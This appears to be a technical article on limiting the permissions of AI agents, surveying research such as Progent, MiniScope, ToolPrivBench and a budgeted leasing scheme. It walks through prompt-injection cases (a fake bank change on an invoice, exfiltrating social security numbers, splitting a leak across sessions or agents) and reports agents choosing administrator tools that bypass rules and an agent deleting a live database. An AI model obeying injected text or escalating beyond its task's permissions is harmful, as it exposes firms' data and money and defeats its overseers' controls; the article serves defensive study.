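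S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A permission survives only if both scopes contain it, while a prohibition survives if either one does.

The gateway also keeps a damage budget. Each resource r has a number, blast(r), between 0 and 1, for how much harm its misuse could cause. Each principal pᵢ in the chain has a ceiling βmax and an amount already used, βused. Its maximal blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to use and that still fit within its budget:

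BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βused(pᵢ)}

Under the theorem, BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) for every principal in the chain after the first, so an agent can never reach a resource that its delegator could not reach.

Suppose the invoices folder has a value of 0.2, the ledger 0.6 and the customer database 0.9. Ana starts with a budget of 1 and can reach all three. She gives the main agent a ceiling of 0.8, which excludes the database. The main agent uses 0.3 and then calls a sub-agent whose role covers all three. The sub-agent inherits the ceiling and the 0.3 already used, so it has 0.5 left and can reach only the invoices folder.

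The set of permitted resources cannot grow, because each hand-off takes an intersection. The remaining budget cannot grow either, because ceilings never rise and earlier agents' usage still counts against them. Both parts of BR therefore stay the same or shrink at each step.

The theorem assumes that the gateway always narrows scopes, carries the used budget forward and gives each resource the same value throughout the chain. It also assumes that no attacker controls the gateway or its signing keys. The theorem doesn't guarantee that authority will shrink. If every role is as broad as Ana's and nobody has used any budget, the tenth agent in the chain can reach as much as the first.

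The theorem also fails to cover two situations that could arise in a real firm. R lists only the resources an agent has permission to use, so it would omit a ledger that a sub-agent could reach through the backup program. The theorem also describes only a single chain. If the main agent calls two sub-agents at once and each has 0.5 left, together they could use 1.0 unless the gateway keeps one running total for both.

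### Forbidden combinations and how they performed

The set X contains pairs of action types that are harmless separately but can be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read confidential documents and send outside email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The gateway therefore records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome, provided that X contains at least one pair that each outcome requires, the gateway handles requests one at a time, and X stays fixed during the session. For attacks that need three or more steps, the gateway can also forbid longer sequences.

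He tested the system on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public sets of prompt injection tests. The InjecAgent test checked only whether the gateway refused the attacker's tool call, so without the gateway every attack succeeded by design. In 609 AgentDojo cases, he inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates a model the attacker fully controls, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection.

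| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data, with one pair missing from X | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The second row is the most useful for anyone considering the system. Leaving a single pair off the list allowed about two fifths of the thefts to succeed, and a firm cannot be certain that its own list is complete. Most direct harm also got through, because it requires only one permitted action with harmful details, such as a payment to the wrong account. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from a separate check of each action against the declared task.

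The gateway lowered the agents' completion rate for user tasks across 949 AgentDojo cases. The rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The gateway's checks took less than a millisecond.

Muruaga also ran 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight hand-offs, and all came out as the model predicted. This is good evidence that his program follows his rules, but weaker evidence that the rules suit real work, because he wrote the forbidden pairs for each test himself and reports no data from production. No outside team has attacked the system, and no computer has checked the proofs. One of his own attacks succeeded, as he expected, by reading the data in one session and sending it out in another. This worked because the gateway starts a new record for each session.

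### When narrow agents combine

Two agents can divide the work in the same way as those two sessions. Suppose Ana uses a payroll agent that can read salaries and write summaries to a shared folder. Ben, in marketing, has a newsletter agent that can read the shared folder and send mail to customers. If an injected instruction leads the payroll agent to put salaries in the shared folder, and the newsletter agent includes them in its next mailing, customers receive salary data that neither agent could have sent them alone.

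Attenuation offers some protection. If both agents had received all their authority from Ana, their combined permissions could not exceed hers. But Ana may well have permission both to read salaries and to email customers, because the firm trusts her not to combine the two. And when the agents work for different people, their combined permissions can exceed those of any one person in the firm. The Bounded Agents theorem still holds for Ana's chain and for Ben's. The check on forbidden pairs also misses the combination, because each session contains only half of the pair.

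Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such combinations before the agents start work. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An arrow in the earlier example of the scheduler and the role manager meant that one account could use another's permissions. Parisel's arrows mean only that one agent might influence another, so there will be many more of them.

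To keep the number manageable, he scores each link by how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation. The basic score for two different resources is 2^−(2d+1), where d is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. The whole firm has depth 0 and a department has depth 1, so two resources in different departments score 0.5 and two in the same department score 0.125. For sensitive resources, he multiplies the score by a factor between 1 and 2. When a shared resource links two agents, he scores each pair of a resource the first agent can write to and a resource the second can read, and gives the link the highest of these scores. If the payroll agent can also write to the payroll records and the newsletter agent can read the customer list, their link through the shared folder scores at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the firm would review this link and ignore links within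 a single department, which score at most 0.25.

Parisel also covers agents that act as gatekeepers. An agent that approves access requests may have no access to salary data itself, but anyone who can influence it may be able to get that access. A review of the agent's own permissions could easily miss this.

The method is for screening designs, and Parisel says an arrow is not evidence that data actually flows. He illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't measure how many of the flagged links are dangerous. He treats every messaging link as two-way, because a reply can carry an injected instruction. In a system where one main agent talks to all the others, a low threshold could therefore connect nearly every agent to every other.

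*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind. A main agent passed requests to a database agent and a notification agent that could send email. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to see it. The attacker lacked that permission but could put text in the public table.

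When a user with the right permission later asked a harmless question, the attacker's text could cause the agents to retrieve the private numbers and email them out. Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data in at least one type of attack. Newer models have replaced all five, so the result is a poor guide to how often current ones would fail.

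The access control worked as designed. The user had permission to see the private table, the database agent read it on that user's behalf, and the notification agent sent an email, which was its job. A rule against reading private data and then sending outside mail in the same session should have stopped the leak, but it would also have stopped a manager from sending payroll figures to the firm's accountants. A narrower token for the database agent would have interfered less with legitimate work. One of the harmless questions was which department an employee worked in, and a token for the public table alone would have been enough to answer it. But a person or program would first have had to work out from the question which table was needed.

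## Setting permissions for each task

The permissions a general-purpose agent needs are known only once it has a task, as with the developer's two requests about a GitLab issue. Suppose Ana's firm now lets its invoice agent pay suppliers as well as sort their bills. If she asks it to pay one bill on Monday and list the overdue ones on Tuesday, any fixed set of permissions will either prevent Monday's payment or let the agent make payments on Tuesday, when it doesn't need to.

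Several research groups have therefore built systems that set new permissions for each task. In the common design, the system derives a policy from the user's request, and an enforcement point outside the model checks every tool call against it. If a call falls outside the policy, the enforcement point blocks it or refers it to a person. The systems differ mainly in who or what writes the policy and how detailed it can be.

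### Paying one invoice

Suppose Ana asks the agent to pay a £1,840 invoice from Harlow Paper, a regular supplier. The firm's own records give Harlow's bank account, which ends in 4471. The system turns the request into two rules, and refuses any call that neither rule allows:

- The agent may read messages from Harlow Paper.
- The agent may make a payment if the recipient is account 4471 and the amount is at most £1,840.

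An attacker has added a line to the invoice claiming that Harlow has changed banks and now uses account 9032. The result depends on which call the agent makes after reading it:

| Call | Recipient | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £1,840 to account 4471 | Matches the rule | Within the limit | Allowed |
| Pay £1,840 to account 9032 | Does not match | Within the limit | Refused |

If the injected line causes the model to attempt a payment to account 9032, the enforcement point blocks it. The enforcement point only compares the account number and amount with the rule, so it doesn't have to detect the injection or interpret the invoice.

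This simple rule still lets the agent pay Harlow £1,840 twice, because each payment satisfies it separately. To prevent this, the system has to withdraw the permission after the first payment, or the payment service has to recognise duplicates.

The rule was also easy to write because Ana named the supplier and the amount. If she had just asked the agent to pay this week's invoices, the system would have had to take those details from the invoices, which outsiders write, or from a record the firm trusts, such as its purchase orders.

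Much of the software for building agents leaves this check to developers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found that, by default, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call again, with its actual values, before running it. An agent with a payment tool could therefore pay either account.

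### Letting a language model write the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each request, so that nobody at the firm has to write them by hand. The model is given the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything from outside, and it produces rules much like the two above. A rule can require an exact value, set a numerical limit, check whether a value is on a list or match text against a pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. When Progent refuses a call, by default it sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

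The permissions an agent needs can change partway through a task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent mail and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read other messages and post to Slack. But one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's request and the injected instruction both reach the agent as text returned by a tool, and both require permissions it doesn't have.

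Progent's answer is to let the language model propose changes but not widen the policy by itself. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes replacing P with P′, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical statements can be true) checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent adopts the new policy P′ automatically if the current policy P already allowed everything that P′ allows. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy drops one permission while adding another.

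In the example, letting the agent read mail and post to Slack is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing. Forwarding the inbox would need another expansion, which the approver can refuse even if the language model follows the injected instructions.

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It guarantees that permissions do not grow without approval, but the permissions that remain may still be the wrong ones. Suppose the first policy for "pay this week's invoices" allowed payments to any account. A fooled model could propose restricting payments to account 9032, which belongs to an attacker. Progent would automatically accept this as a narrowing, and the agent could then pay only the attacker. The mistake was in the first policy, which already allowed that payment.

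### How well Progent blocked attacks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public set of tests with ten agent scenarios. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. In the main tests, they automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
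|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, no later changes | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Progent, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent, a careful person reviewing policies | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Progent, every expansion approved | 3.9% |

The Progent paper reports that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. It doesn't report the added delay, which must be noticeable because Progent consults a language model after each tool call.

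Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it could see any of the attacker's text. Only 6% of the later changes were expansions, so a person would have had to approve few of them. The 0% result is less informative about ordinary users, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to just any recipient.

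A system that relies on a language model is open to attacks on that model. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds, including injecting instructions for the policy writer to permit every tool, but these raised the attack success rate only marginally. Most of the failures on ASB occurred instead because the attacker's tool seemed relevant to the task and had a name and description very close to those of a legitimate tool.

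A firm using a better model would gain less from Progent than the 39.9% starting point suggests. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without any defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. Progent still cut successful attacks by about nine tenths, but it prevented far fewer attacks in absolute terms.

Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a language model selects the tools for a task in advance and removes the rest. It blocked fewer attacks and interfered more with legitimate work. If a task requires the payment tool, such a filter has to keep it available, which leaves the agent able to pay anyone.

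AgenTRIM also allows or blocks whole tools, but it chooses which to allow again at each step, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* The agent could then lose access to the payment tool while reading invoices and regain it when it was time to pay.

PAuth's permissions are closer to Progent's in detail, but the service that carries out the action enforces them. A task authorises only the specific operations it implies, such as one transfer of a stated sum to a stated person, and the service refuses any other request. The bank would therefore refuse the payment to account 9032 even if the agent had bypassed the firm's own enforcement point. However, every bank, mail provider and shop would have to support the scheme.

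### Finding the smallest set of permissions

A language model that writes policies can make mistakes even when there is no attacker. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary calculation instead. Before acting, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any the agent doesn't already have. It then checks each call and adds the user's real credential only to those that pass, so the agent never holds the credential.

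Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to answer an email about a film night. The email contains an injected instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete messages as well as send them. A user who only wanted a reply may notice that something is wrong. MiniScope relies on the user to refuse and doesn't try to detect the injection.

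Finding the smallest set takes some work because many operations are available through more than one scope. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For each scope v, let xᵥ be 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

on the condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

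Suppose the invoice agent has to read a message and label it "paid", and the mail service offers these three scopes (invented for the example):

| Scope | Operations it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read messages, read contacts | 2 |
| Labeller | Add labels, create labels | 2 |
| Organiser | Read messages, add labels, delete messages | 3 |

Reader and Labeller together cover the plan with a total weight of 4. Organiser covers it alone with a weight of 3, so the solver selects Organiser, which also lets the agent delete mail. Most people would probably rather let the agent see the contacts and create labels than let it delete mail.

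Neither choice contains the other, and removing anything from either would stop the agent from doing the job. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that real permission systems also contain pairs of permissions that are both minimal for a task. Microsoft gives its permissions numerical privilege ratings, and in one such pair both permissions have the same rating. Somebody has to decide whether deleting mail is worse than reading contacts, although the phrase "least privilege" suggests that there is one right answer. Zhu and colleagues let developers assign a different weight to each scope, which moves that decision to the developer.

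Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to the time an agent took. Its solver also found that six connectors already in use, which link AI assistants to other services, had more access than they needed. The researchers measured the size of the permission sets, the delay and the effort for users, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops.

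MiniScope's policies are much coarser than Progent's. A scope for making payments covers every recipient and every amount, so MiniScope would have allowed the payment to account 9032. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit so that MiniScope can ask the user fewer questions.

### Measuring what a policy leaves open

Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions, for comparison with their solver. Commercial models scored 70–83% for finding the optimal set, and open models scored 20–34%. Using a model cost an estimated 6 cents more per request. AuthBench tests this skill in coding agents by asking models to write a minimal set of permissions while under an instruction to follow least privilege. The MiniScope results suggest that a firm should check a model's choice of permissions before accepting it. Progent's low attack rates are consistent with this,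 because a policy can be wider than necessary and still happen to exclude what a particular attacker wants.

Ajar addresses this weakness of attack tests by measuring the privilege that a defence still allows. Suppose one policy allows payments only to account 4471, up to £1,840, and another allows payments to any of the firm's 300 suppliers, up to £50,000. Both would score perfectly against an attack that requests a payment to account 9032, because both refuse it. But a dishonest supplier could get far more money under the wider policy. Attack success rates depend on which attacks the testers thought of, so a firm choosing between defences needs to know what each one would still permit.

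### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a simpler limit on combinations than Muruaga's list of forbidden pairs. It concerns three properties an agent may have:

- It processes material that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or there must be some other reliable check on them. The reasoning is that an injected instruction can steal data only if the agent reads the instruction, can reach the data and can send it out.

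The invoice-paying agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' invoices, has access to the firm's accounts and can send money. The firm could split the work between an agent that reads invoices but cannot pay, and another that pays but sees only entries Ana has approved. If the reading agent passed its notes directly to the paying agent, the notes could include a malicious instruction, and the pair would again have all three properties.

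A developer can apply the rule without knowing the agent's future tasks or keeping a complete list of dangerous pairs. But the rule doesn't distinguish between a £5 payment and a £50,000 one, and it requires supervision even for an ordinary email assistant that reads incoming mail and sends replies. An agent limited to two properties can also still cause harm by its own mistakes. The Replit agent deleted a live database although no attacker had written anything it read.

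### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

A policy limits what an agent can do, but within that limit the agent may have several ways to do the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones agents choose. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, from healthcare to cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three have more power than the task needs, such as administrator access or the ability to skip approval checks.

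In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried the normal enrolment tool and received an error message with an instruction to retry because the service was momentarily unreachable. It immediately switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, although it could have retried or used either of two other ordinary tools.

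Yang and colleagues built this error into the experiment. The first call to each ordinary tool fails for a temporary reason unrelated to permissions, and the next call to that tool succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. Each agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%. Agents most often chose administrator access or tools that skipped safety checks, and least often chose tools that affected more users or systems than the task required.

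Failures had a large effect even on the careful agents. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more scenarios, and after trying two in another 35.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. The least successful was general safety training, which teaches an agent to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A second model's over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is understandable, because enrolling a student is a harmless request, so the agent has nothing to refuse.

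Telling the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions helped more, but the effect weakened once tools started to fail.

Training aimed directly at the problem worked best. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of good choices, then let them practise, with a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools and a penalty of 1 for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Some of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark. Real services sometimes stay down for hours, but in the practice scenarios, as in the test, an ordinary tool always worked at the second attempt, so a model could do well just by learning to retry.

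The scenarios are also easier to judge than many real choices. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that human reviewers discarded cases in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. They would probably have discarded a choice like the one between Organiser and the other two mail scopes.

### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

An agent may pick the more powerful tool partly because it hasn't been told which tool is more powerful. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues tested this by running all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models, with a label at the end of each tool's description. Each label gave the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. For example, the normal tool for changing an employee's manager had the label "write, cost 3/10", while a tool that edited the staff database directly had "administer,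 cost 8/10". The agents were free to ignore the labels.

Each model worked under five conditions: no label, the label alone, an instruction to follow least privilege, the label and instruction together, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time. The irrelevant label showed whether any extra text had the same effect.

The privilege labels made agents less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. This premature use fell by 3 to 19 percentage points on seven of the models. It did not measurably change on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it was already rare. The response-time labels did not reliably reduce premature use on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it by 12 points.

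But the labels often only delayed the agent's use of a powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and then switched to the same powerful tool. ToolPrivBench doesn't count this switch as over-privileged, although a retry would have worked. With both the labels and the instruction, which advises retrying, the agent repeated its first call and succeeded.

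Parkinson and colleagues therefore also measured safe completion, meaning that the agent finished the task without using a powerful tool at all:

| Model | Premature use, no label | Premature use, label | Premature use, label and instruction | Safe completion, no label | Safe completion, label | Safe completion, label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
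| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

With the label alone, the share of scenarios in which DeepSeek used a powerful tool at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The results also suggest that ToolPrivBench's original measure is too lenient. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool prematurely in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

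An agent can have a low rate of safe completion without behaving badly. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. A firm may well prefer that to an agent that keeps going. The instruction alone worked better for Claude than the combination, raising its rate of safe completion to 30.0%.

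Tool errors caused most of the over-privileged choices, at least in the two small Qwen models that Parkinson and colleagues also tested with every tool working. In those scenarios, the models used a powerful tool only 8.1% and 6.1% of the time. A firm might therefore reduce over-privileged choices as much by making ordinary tools reliable, or having the runtime retry them automatically, as by using any label.

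The experiment used favourable labels, which separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones in every scenario, and ran each condition only once per model, with the tools in one order. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers still left most of the benefit on the two models that Parkinson and colleagues tried. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it also means that agents will act on labels that are partly wrong. Someone who could edit a tool's description might give a dangerous tool a low cost. Labels are easy enough to add to be worthwhile, but the system still needs an enforcement point to refuse administrator access to agents that shouldn't have it.

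### Harm within the task's own permissions

Even the most accurate policy has to permit the actions a task needs, and some attacks use only those actions. If Harlow Paper sends a bill for goods it never delivered and Ana asks the agent to pay it, the policy allows the payment because the recipient and amount both match the rule. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests. In both, false information leads a travel agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another. They argue that a person reading the same information would be misled too. That is a fair reason not to count these attacks against Progent, but it still doesn't prevent the wrong booking.

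An attacker may not need the agent to make a forbidden call. Suppose injected text causes the agent to tell Ana that a paid invoice is still outstanding. Progent doesn't check what an agent writes to its user, so the false report reaches her. She then asks for a second payment, and the system writes a policy that allows it.

Many small permitted actions can also add up to something nobody intended, as when an agent makes fifty payments, each just below the limit. Surapani and colleagues describe capping this accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

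Permissions are also harder to set for some tools than for others. The payment tool was easy to control because its calls have separate fields for the recipient and the amount. An agent that operates a web browser may only have tools for typing and for clicking at a position on the screen. The same click could open a menu on one page and send £50,000 on another, so a rule about screen positions would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these must specify the action the click triggers. The website's developers must provide descriptions of what those messages mean, and deriving the right policy automatically from a plain-English request remains an open problem.

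Permissions for command lines are harder still to set. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs any command it writes. Limiting this tool to the command that runs the firm's software tests is not enough, because the agent's job includes editing those tests. It can put code that deletes a database in a test file and then run the permitted command, which the enforcement point will allow. The firm therefore has to limit what the command can reach while it runs, by using a container and an account with few permissions.

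## Temporary access and approval

An account with few permissions will eventually need one it doesn't have. The firm can grant that permission permanently, which is how standing access builds up, or grant it for one job and revoke it automatically afterwards. With temporary grants, a person or program has to decide many more requests.

### One loan of access

Suppose the ledger lists one of Harlow Paper's bills twice, and Ana asks the invoice agent to delete the duplicate. The agent can normally read the ledger but not write to it.

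1. Request: at 10:00 the agent asks the issuer, the component that creates credentials, for 15 minutes of write access to the ledger, and names the task.
2. Decision: the issuer checks that the request is within the most this agent may ever have. It then approves the request under a rule or asks a person.
3. Credential: the issuer creates a credential that permits writing to the ledger and stops working at 10:15.
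4. Use: the runtime presents the credential, the ledger accepts it, and the agent deletes the duplicate at 10:02.
5. Expiry: from 10:15 the ledger refuses the credential. Nobody has to remember to withdraw it.
6. Record: the log shows the request, who or what approved it, and each change the agent made.

Cloud services already offer the components for temporary access. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a "permission boundary" that limits what an agent's role can do, even if someone later changes the role's policy. It also warns against widening an agent's permissions every time it gets an access error, because people rarely remove the added permissions later.

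If the agent makes one such correction a month, its temporary credentials are valid for a total of three hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a standing credential. An old copy of a temporary credential found in a log will almost certainly have expired. Expiry might also have prevented the first step at Hugging Face, where the OpenAI agents found 14 users' working credentials in a public dataset.

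Temporary access helps much less against prompt injection. The agent reads a stranger's invoice during the same job for which it has the extra access, and an agent that follows an injected instruction can request access again. A program can also do a lot in fifteen minutes. On 11 July the agents at Hugging Face averaged about 80 actions every fifteen minutes. The Replit agent could delete a database with a single command, and the expiry of its access would not restore the data.

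### The delay before a revocation takes effect

Suppose Ana notices that the agent is deleting the wrong ledger entries and revokes its temporary access. How soon this stops the agent depends on how the ledger checks credentials.

The credential may be a signed token that contains its expiry time. The ledger can then check it without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But the ledger doesn't receive Ana's cancellation, so it accepts the token until 10:15. If the ledger instead checks every request with the issuer, the cancellation takes effect immediately, but each request takes longer and an outage at the issuer blocks every request.

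A common compromise is to store the issuer's response for a few minutes. If the ledger stores responses for five minutes and last checked at 10:03, an agent whose credential is then cancelled can keep deleting entries until 10:08. Parkinson and colleagues add that requests already in progress will finish under the cancelled credential. They also note that GitHub's temporary tokens for apps last an hour, so a firm that wants shorter access must revoke the tokens early or put its own program between the agent and GitHub.

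Revocation remains a weak point in practice. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, a draft NIST report identifies a continuing serious risk to US government systems in how systems protect, validate and revoke tokens.

### Pricing access by risk

An issuer that judges each request for temporary access separately may approve fifty reasonable requests that together give an agent far too much access. One remedy is to give each agent an access budget and deduct more from it for riskier access.

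The idea goes back to December 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported on sharing secret intelligence more widely. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2004), JASON called the existing system of classification and clearances broken. It wanted agencies to let risk rise to its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)" instead of minimising it.

JASON proposed measuring risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the report's example that a paper copy is riskier than a single viewing on a secure screen. Employees might get new tokens each year, and those who ran out would have to ask a manager for more. The Federation of American Scientists thought the report neglected the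 bureaucratic interests that the old system served, and what it would take to overcome them.

Parkinson and colleagues trace how researchers developed the idea. A 2007 design added a graded range between "allow" and "deny" where access was possible at a price. A 2008 paper proposed a market where employees could buy risk tokens, and a 2010 scheme punished people who used up their budgets.

The most complete version was budget-aware role-based access control, which Farzad Salim set out in a 2012 doctoral thesis and, with colleagues, in a 2013 paper. Users paid for permissions from a budget that expired at the end of each round. Moving to a more powerful role multiplied the price, and the multiplier was infinite where separation of duty forbade the move. This gave users a reason to choose the cheapest role that would do the job. Users who ran out of budget could expect an audit.

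Salim and his colleagues noted that budget decisions would burden users, that users might spend their remaining budget before a round ended to avoid losing it, and that someone had to price every task. An agent can compare prices before every action without getting tired, so the burden on users is no longer a problem. But the threat of an audit does not deter an agent, so the system has to enforce the budget.

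### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues adapted these budgets for agents in October 2026 and called the result elastic least privilege. It has four main parts:

- The baseline is the set of permissions the agent always has, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can borrow without a change of policy. The agent's owner sets this in advance.
- The ceiling is a set of rules about what the agent may never do or combine in one session, whatever its budget. One of them is Meta's Rule of Two.
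- A lease is a loan of one permission for a limited time. In the paper's example, the agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20.

Borrowed permissions cost budget for every minute the agent keeps them, even if it doesn't use them. The total cost per minute is

ρ = s · Σ h(g) · w(g)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission g. The weight w(g) is its power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

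The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to breaking a ceiling rule. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, an agent that has read untrusted text has one of the three properties, so s is 1.5. If it also has access to private data, s is 3. The issuer refuses anything that would add the third property.

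The last factor, h(g), starts at 1 and grows with each recent request, including refused ones. In the example, each request adds at most 0.25 to the next one's factor, and this increase halves every 30 minutes. A burst of requests therefore raises the factor quickly.

The budget refills steadily, and if it reaches zero the issuer withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. This puts a limit on exposure. If e(t) is the total power of the borrowed permissions at time t, then between times t₀ and t₁

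∫ e(t) dt ≤ b₀ + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

where b₀ is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is any extra budget the owner grants. With 600 units at the start and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can have at most 900 units of exposure in an hour, equal to 15 read permissions for the whole hour. The limit holds because the agent pays at least one unit for each unit of power per minute, and it holds whether or not the agent pays any attention to prices.

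### A build fix and an injected instruction

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding assistant whose user has one public and 48 private repositories and contributes to someone else's public repository. The assistant's baseline lets it read the issues (bug reports and requests) on the two public repositories. Strangers can write issues, so each session starts with untrusted text.

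At minute 40 the user asks the assistant to repair a failing build in the public repository. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing read and write access together uses 12, because writing is more powerful and publishing is a second Rule of Two property. The assistant borrows read access first and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then borrows write access too, at a combined rate of 14 instead of 12 because this is a second request, and returns both permissions six minutes later. The job uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

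Most of this saving comes from returning the access promptly. If the assistant had borrowed both permissions at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units. Early return therefore saves 96 of the 147 units, and reading before writing saves the other 51.

At minute 90 the user asks for a summary of the issues on the other public repository. One issue contains an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the assistant obeys:

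| Minute | What the assistant tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92–99 | Borrows read access to one private repository a minute | The issuer agrees, and the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | Asks to open a pull request, a proposed code change that the public can see | The ceiling forbids it |
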